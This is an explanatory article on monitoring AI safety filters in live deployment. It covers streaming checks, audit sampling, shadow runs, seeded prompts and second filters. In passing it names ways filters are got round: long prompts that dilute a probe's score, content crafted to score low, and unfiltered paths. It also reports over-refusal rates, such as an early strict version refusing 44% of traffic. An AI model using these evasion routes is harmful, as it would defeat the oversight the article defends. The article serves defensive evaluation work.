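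In asynchronous mode, Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violation. In its example, a user asks for song lyrics, and the filter's result covers 991 characters that the user has already received. Microsoft advises customers to remove flagged text from the screen when the signal arrives. It suggests asynchronous mode for uses such as internal programming tools, and the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. Customers had to apply to use asynchronous mode when Microsoft (2023) introduced it, but now any customer can turn it on.

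The customer's software also has to keep reading until the filter's last verdict arrives. In Microsoft's example of a harmless reply, that verdict comes after the message that marks the end of the model's text. A program that stopped reading at that message would miss the verdict on the last part of the text.

Defaults differ between products. OpenAI's Guardrails, a code library for adding checks to a product, waits for all the checks to finish unless the developer turns streaming on. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that with streaming, text that breaks the rules may briefly appear. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a similar library, but when a developer enables streaming with output filters, by default it sends each piece of text to the user before checking it. A developer who moved from AWS's filter to NVIDIA's and kept the default streaming order would no longer have text checked before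 users see it, even without loosening any rule.

NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives three sample settings. The filter reads each new piece of a reply together with some tokens from the previous piece, so that it can check sentences that span both. The table applies the settings to a 1,000-token reply. The last column assumes that the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pieces, whatever their length, and that its errors are independent.

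| Setting | New tokens per piece | Tokens carried over | Checks | Tokens the filter reads | Unchecked tokens the user may see | Harmless replies stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 200 | 50 | 5 | 1,200 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Low latency | 50 | 20 | 20 | 1,380 | 50 | 2.0% |
| Safety first | 300 | 75 | 4 | 1,225 | 0 | 0.4% |

Smaller pieces expose the user to less unchecked text, but they give the filter more chances to raise a false alarm. Errors on neighbouring pieces are probably related, so the filter would stop a smaller share of replies than in the table. A test on complete replies would not measure that share, because with these settings the filter never reads a complete reply of this length.

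The filter may also miss harm that becomes clear only over a long passage. With the default settings, it checks at most 250 tokens at a time, and only passages of up to 51 tokens are certain to appear whole in one check. A developer who tests the filter on whole replies and then runs it on pieces has introduced a distribution shift.

A filter that checks each piece of text before releasing it can still let the user see the start of a harmful passage. If the passage begins at the end of one piece, its opening words may look harmless there, so the filter releases that piece and blocks only the next one.

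Anthropic's service can also stop a reply midway. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the stream then ends with the stop reason "refusal", and the developer's software receives a category and an explanation. An earlier version of the page, *Streaming refusals*, shows a reply that breaks off after "Hello" and warns that the service adds no message for the user. Unless the developer adds a message, the user may mistake a partial answer for a complete one.

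Timing can also matter for security. In June, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) disclosed a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that involved a timing fault. Microsoft has fully fixed the flaw, according to its *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026).

Late checks are more dangerous when a program acts on the output. An application can remove text from a screen, but the shop may not be able to recover a payment. The payment program should therefore wait until the reply is complete, the filter has returned its final result and the validator has accepted the order. The delay matters little because no customer reads a refund order as the model writes it.

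## How to detect failures in live traffic

Customers may complain when a filter wrongly blocks them, but when it lets a harmful request through, nothing looks unusual and the sender got what they wanted. Errors in structured outputs are also reported unevenly. A customer refunded $3.99 for a $39.90 kettle will write to the shop, but one refunded $399 may not.

In the hypothetical product with 1,000,000 requests a day, the filter wrongly flags 9,998 harmless requests and misses 60 harmful ones. If one in a hundred wrongly blocked users complains, the company receives roughly 100 complaints a day about false alarms and perhaps none about misses. A company that responds only to complaints will keep raising the threshold for flagging, and its filter will miss more harmful requests.

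On a public platform, other people can report what the filter missed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. This share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Many people don't report harm, and some were looking for the content. In a private chat with an assistant, there is usually nobody else to report what the filter missed.

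Automated tests can also miss failures. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) reports that in one system for running AI agents, a person looking at the product as a user found about 70% of the silent failures, while thousands of tests kept passing.

### What a clean audit rules out

A company can measure false alarms by reading a random sample of flagged requests. To find misses, it has to read requests that passed, and almost all of those are harmless. High overall accuracy can hide misses when few requests are harmful. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) describes a simple keyword filter for 1.7 million news comments, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments.

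Suppose that a share p of the passed requests is harmful. The chance that n random ones include no harmful request is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

`(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05`

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

`p ≈ 3/n`

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that nobody observed in a trial.

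The hypothetical filter passes 989,862 requests a day. If the company reads 3,000 of them at random and finds nothing harmful, the upper limit on the share that are harmful is 0.1%, or about 990 misses a day. The true number is 60, and an audit of this size would find none of them 83% of the time. If the filter broke and let all 200 harmful requests through, the audit would still find nothing harmful 55% of the time. To bring the limit down to 100 misses a day, the company would have to read about 30,000 passed requests without finding a harmful one.

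The limit also holds only if the reviewers recognise every harmful request they review. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked as well as how many patients they studied. If the company's reviewers recognise only 80% of harmful requests, the limit rises from 990 misses to about 1,240.

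The rule applies to subgroups too, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety. If only 150 of the 3,000 requests are in Portuguese, the miss rate among passed Portuguese requests could still be 2% even if the audit finds no misses.

Estimating the rate of a rare event takes far more labeled samples than setting an upper limit on it. Wei and colleagues calculate that measuring a rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value requires labeling 95,941 random samples. At the invented product's rate of about 0.006%, the same precision would require about 1.6 million, more than the number of requests the filter passes in a day.

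### Sampling by score

Reviewers find more misses if they concentrate on requests that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the company takes the 9,900 highest-scoring passed requests, about 1% of the total, and reads a random sample of 1,000. If five are harmful, the rate is 0.5%, which suggests about 50 misses in this group.

Five is a small count, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 16 to 115 misses. The textbook formula based on the normal curve would give 6 to 93. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, describes this kind of sampling at YouTube and warns that the textbook intervals are unreliable when violations are rare.

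The other 980,000 passed requests are still unread. If the company reads 2,000 of them at random and finds nothing, the 3/n rule allows up to 1,470 misses there. To estimate the total, it adds up the score groups:

`estimated misses = Σₕ Nₕ × kₕ/nₕ`

Here Nₕ is the number of passed requests in group h, nₕ is the number read and kₕ is the number found harmful. Each harmful request found in the top group adds about 10 to the estimate, and each one found in the bottom group adds 490. Finding just one in the bottom group would therefore raise the estimate from 50 to 540.

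Low-scoring misses are hard to count, but a company can't ignore them, because they are the requests the filter misjudges most. For example, a probe that averages over a very long prompt gives a hidden attack almost the same score as ordinary code. A company that samples only near the threshold will never see such an attack.

Liu shows that the sampling rate should rise with the square root of the expected share of violations. If one group has 100 times the share of another, reviewers should sample it at about 10 times the rate. Liu also suggests drawing between 10% and 50% of the sample regardless of score, because people who post banned content may learn to make it score low. Pinterest's system adds a small constant to every item's weight for a similar purpose.

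Sampling by score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in Pinterest's samples. Wei and colleagues estimate that it would cut the labels needed in six Reddit communities by 15% to 42%. But favoring high-scoring items too strongly can widen the interval. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting items by their score narrowed the interval by about 46%, while weighting them by the fourth power of the score made it 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself.

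The labels can also distort the result. Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples, and the share it measures is

`measured share = r·θ + f·(1 − θ)`

where θ is the true share of violations, r is the share of violations that the labeller recognises and f is its false-positive rate. If θ and f are both 0.1%, about half of the violations it reports are false. Misses in the invented product are rarer still. A labeller with the same f that read every passed request would report about 990 harmless ones as harmful, alongside at most 60 real misses, so people would have to check its finds. Pinterest treats a sudden rise as suspect until it has rerun the labelling and experts have checked the items that affect the estimate most.

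Unfinished reviews can cause a similar distortion. Liu notes that reviewers may start with the highest scores to remove bad content quickly. A rate calculated before the reviewers finish therefore leaves out mostly low-scoring items.

### Running a filter without acting on it

In shadow operation, a new filter scores live requests but doesn't block any. The company learns how often the filter would flag real traffic, what it costs to run and where it disagrees with the current filter. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a release process in which new rules first run in shadow on a sample of traffic and then block a limited share of it. A person has to approve each activation.

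Counting flags requires no labels, but someone has to read a sample of the flagged requests to find out how many are false alarms. Shadow operation, in which the new filter flags requests without blocking them, doesn't show which harmful requests the filter misses, how users will react to being blocked, or whether blocking works.

Wu ran into that last problem with an automatic observer that looks for internal errors a language model has turned into plausible text, such as an error page written up as news of a crisis. Shadow operation exposed a systematic false alarm on the first live run, and Wu fixed it before the observer could act on anything. But a piece of code meant to act on the observer's verdicts did nothing and raised no error. Shadow operation can't reveal this kind of fault, because a filter in shadow isn't supposed to have any effect.

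Once the observer was fully active, it raised no alarms in 12 days. Wu had decided beforehand to report the share of correct alarms as undefined in this case, because there were no alarms to count. The lack of alarms is also weak evidence that there were no errors to find. If detectable errors occurred on one day in five, 12 days would still pass without one about 7% of the time.

### Known cases and stored requests

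A company can also send its own labelled test prompts through the live system, which is called seeding. If it seeds 100 harmful prompts a day and detection falls from 75% to 37%, the number caught will fall from about 75 to about 37 on the first day. The company has to mark the test prompts so that they don't trigger a real payment or a ban, and it has to put the mark somewhere the filter has no access to.

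The test should check what the user receives as well as the filter's verdict. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that during a test of Anthropic's classifiers, a deployment error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. A log of the classifier's verdicts would not have shown this error.

Seeded cases reveal a disabled filter, an unprotected path or a misread verdict, but only in forms someone thought to test. Wu's rules caught all six known incidents in a test set but none of four new patterns. Wu also switched off each rule in turn to confirm that the old incident it guarded against then got through, since a test that still passes with the rule off isn't testing the rule.

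For ordinary traffic, a company can replay stored requests after each change and compare the new verdicts with the old ones. A person needs to review only the verdicts that changed. Some verdicts would have changed without the update, so the company should measure how often the old version's verdicts change when it reruns the same requests, and subtract that rate from the rate of changes after the update. Replay can't find errors that both versions make, and it becomes less useful as traffic changes.

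The stored set should include more than a random sample. *Persona Guardrail* combines a sample of live traffic with difficult cases, and with clear-cut cases that every version must get right. Sharma and colleagues recommend separate tests for known weaknesses, because a new system can get worse in one of those areas while its overall score improves.

Threats that a filter is known to have missed are good additions to checks on live traffic. The security company Sangfor put a guardrail into production on March 30, 2026. According to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), every update since then has responded to a threat that the live version let through. By June, an automated system had closed 14 of these 15 gaps. The remaining one involved a language with little training data, and the company passed it to human specialists. This record covers only the threats that somebody noticed,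 so it can't show how many others got through.

### A second filter

Running a second filter on the same traffic can reveal harmful requests that the first filter scored low. But most disagreements will be false alarms. If the first filter passes 990,000 harmless requests and the second independently flags 1% of them, that produces about 9,900 false alarms. Reviewers can read a random sample of the disagreements or start with the ones the second filter scored highest.

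The overlap between two filters also gives a rough estimate of what both miss. If their errors are independent, then

`total harmful ≈ a·b/m`

where a and b are the numbers of harmful requests that each filter catches and m is the number that both catch. Suppose the first filter catches 140 of the 200 harmful requests, the second catches 120, and both catch 100. The formula gives a total of 168, which implies that the first filter missed 28. It actually missed 60. The estimate is too low because the filters tend to catch the same obvious requests and miss the same difficult ones.

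Two guard models built from the same language model, or trained on the same data, probably make many of the same errors. A probe and a guard model from another company are a better pair, though both may fail on a language that neither was trained on. Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from the models that enforce its rules, so its measurements depend less on enforcement thresholds.

### Alarms for parts of the traffic

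A serious failure for one client may hardly change the overall figures. Suppose one client's software sends 20,000 of the million daily requests, and a change in its message format raises its false-positive rate from 1% to 9.2%. That client's flagged requests rise from about 200 to 1,840, but the overall flag rate rises only from 1.01% to 1.18%. A separate alarm for each client would catch this at once. Separate alarms for each language, message length and model version would catch similar failures, and they can track the share of unreadable verdicts or rejected orders as well as the flag rate.

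Setting too many alarms leads to frequent false alarms. Ten languages, five length bands, 20 clients and two model versions make 2,000 combinations. If each combination has an alarm that goes off by chance once in 100 days, the company will get about 20 false alarms a day. If it instead sets one alarm for each language, length band, client and model version, it will have 37 alarms and get about one false alarm every three days.

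The company needs labels to measure how many harmful requests the filter misses in each group, because flag rates don't show this. Pinterest draws one sample a day and uses it for breakdowns by country, age of content and part of the site. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, it can typically detect a relative change of 5% to 6.5% week to week. Dobi and colleagues found that ambiguous rules and changes in topic often cause more of the daily variation than sampling does, and adding labels doesn't reduce the variation they cause.

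The methods make different demands on labels and privacy:

| Method | Labels needed | Access to users' text |
|---|---|---|
| Random or score-based audit | One for every request read | People or a labelling model read it |
| Shadow operation | None to count flags, some to count false alarms | The new filter reads it, and reviewers read some flagged requests |
| Seeded cases | Known in advance | None |
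| Replay | Only for changed verdicts | The company has to store it |
| Second filter | Only for disagreements | The second filter reads it, possibly at another company |
| Alarms by group | None for flag rates | None beyond what the filter already reads |

Pinterest gives its labelling model the content without the user's identity, and limits who can see the samples and how long the samples are kept. A company whose contracts forbid it from reading customers' messages can still use seeded cases and alarms, but it can't measure its miss rate.

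### Anthropic's measurements

An early version of Anthropic's classifiers, built to be as strict as possible, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Sharma and colleagues tested a later version, which covered only chemical weapons, on 5,000 randomly sampled conversations from free and paying users. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. That rise in refusals amounts to 19 conversations, so the true rise could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

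In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems on live traffic. The costs are relative to the oldest system.

| System | Queries refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 0.050% | 3.5% |

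The last system refuses slightly more than the one before it but uses about an eighth as much compute. Its probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier for a second check.

The paper gives conflicting sources for the 0.050% rate. A caption attributes all four rates to the first week after deployment, but the main text attributes this one to shadow operation between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. If the main text is correct, 0.050% is the share of queries that the system would have refused.

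Cunningham and colleagues also compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the 0.05% is a share of queries and the 0.38% is a rise measured per conversation. Each query in a conversation is another chance of a refusal, so a rate of 0.073% per query becomes about 0.36% per conversation with five independent queries. It is fairer to compare the 0.05% with the 0.073% in the table, which makes the improvement about a third.

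Measuring a refusal rate requires no labeled data, and the rate sets an upper limit on false alarms. The newest system refuses 0.05% of queries, so it wrongly refuses at most 0.05%. But a filter that is switched off refuses no queries at all, so a low refusal rate is not evidence that a filter misses few of the queries it should block.

Even a change in the flag rate can be hard to notice or interpret. If the invented filter stopped catching harmful requests, its daily flags would fall by 140, from 10,138 to 9,998, but chance alone moves that count by about 100 from day to day. In a system with only 500 flags a day, a drop of 140 would be easy to see, but the company might mistake it for a drop in false alarms.

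### Which signal exposes which failure

| Failure | Signal most likely to expose it |
|---|---|
| A rare format fails every time | Flag and error rates by client |
| The filter learned to recognise its training datasets | Audit of live requests, partly random |
| Long prompts dilute the score | Seeded harmful prompts of different lengths |
| A change of style changes the verdict | Invariance tests on stored requests |
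| The guard can't read an encoding | A second filter of a different kind |
| A model update raises or lowers the false-positive rate | Estimated-rate check on stored harmless prompts |
| A model update lowers detection | Seeded harmful prompts |
| The guard returns no readable verdict | Share of unreadable verdicts, by model version |
| The parser reads "unsafe" as "safe" | Seeded prompts, checked by what the user receives |
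| The filter is down and requests pass unfiltered | Count of requests without a filter result |
| A valid order contains a wrong amount | Comparison of payments with order records |
| A library ignores part of the schema | Seeded orders that break each rule |
| A model host loses tool calls | Tool calls per request, by host |
| The validator and the payment program read a field differently | Test orders sent through the payment program |
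| A folder or app bypasses the check | One seeded case for every path |
| The user sees text before the filter has checked it | Log of what the user received before each verdict |

Operators can track most of these signals without access to users' messages. But to detect the failures that are hardest to anticipate, such as a filter that learned the wrong thing from its training data, someone has to read live requests that the filter passed.

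### When to block, ask a person or roll back

Blocking makes sense when the company can't undo the action and a delay does little harm. If a refund has no readable verdict, or its amount doesn't match the order, the shop should hold the payment. For an ordinary chat message without a verdict, blocking is often the worse choice, because nearly all such messages are harmless. Blocking makes more sense for a filter against weapons instructions, because a single miss could do far more damage than many refusals.

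A human reviewer can help if they have information the filter lacks, such as the customer's earlier emails, and few enough cases to read properly. At one minute each, the invented product's 10,138 daily flags would take 169 hours, the work of about 21 full-time reviewers. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) warns that when too many low-risk cases go to people, teams start to bypass the check or approve cases mechanically, and it recommends monitoring reviewers' workload and queue length. The company can also add cases with known answers to the queue to test whether reviewers still judge them correctly.

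Rolling back is usually the best response when a signal changes right after an update and the previous version worked. The company can look for the cause afterwards. It has to restore the model, threshold, prompt template and parser together, and should check that the old version is running. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that displays the saved version of its rules separately from the version in force, since the two can differ. A rollback won't help if the traffic has changed or the old version has the same fault, and it may be impossible if a provider has retired the old model.

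The invented company should decide what will trigger a rollback before it sees the results. Wu wrote down the conditions for activating the observer before reading the shadow data, because people who build a detector want it to succeed. The company could test a new filter each day on 100 harmful prompts drawn at random from a larger set. If the filter should catch 75, the company could roll it back when it catches fewer than 65. A filter working as expected would fall below 65 by chance on about one day in 100, while one whose detection rate had fallen to 37% would do so almost every day.
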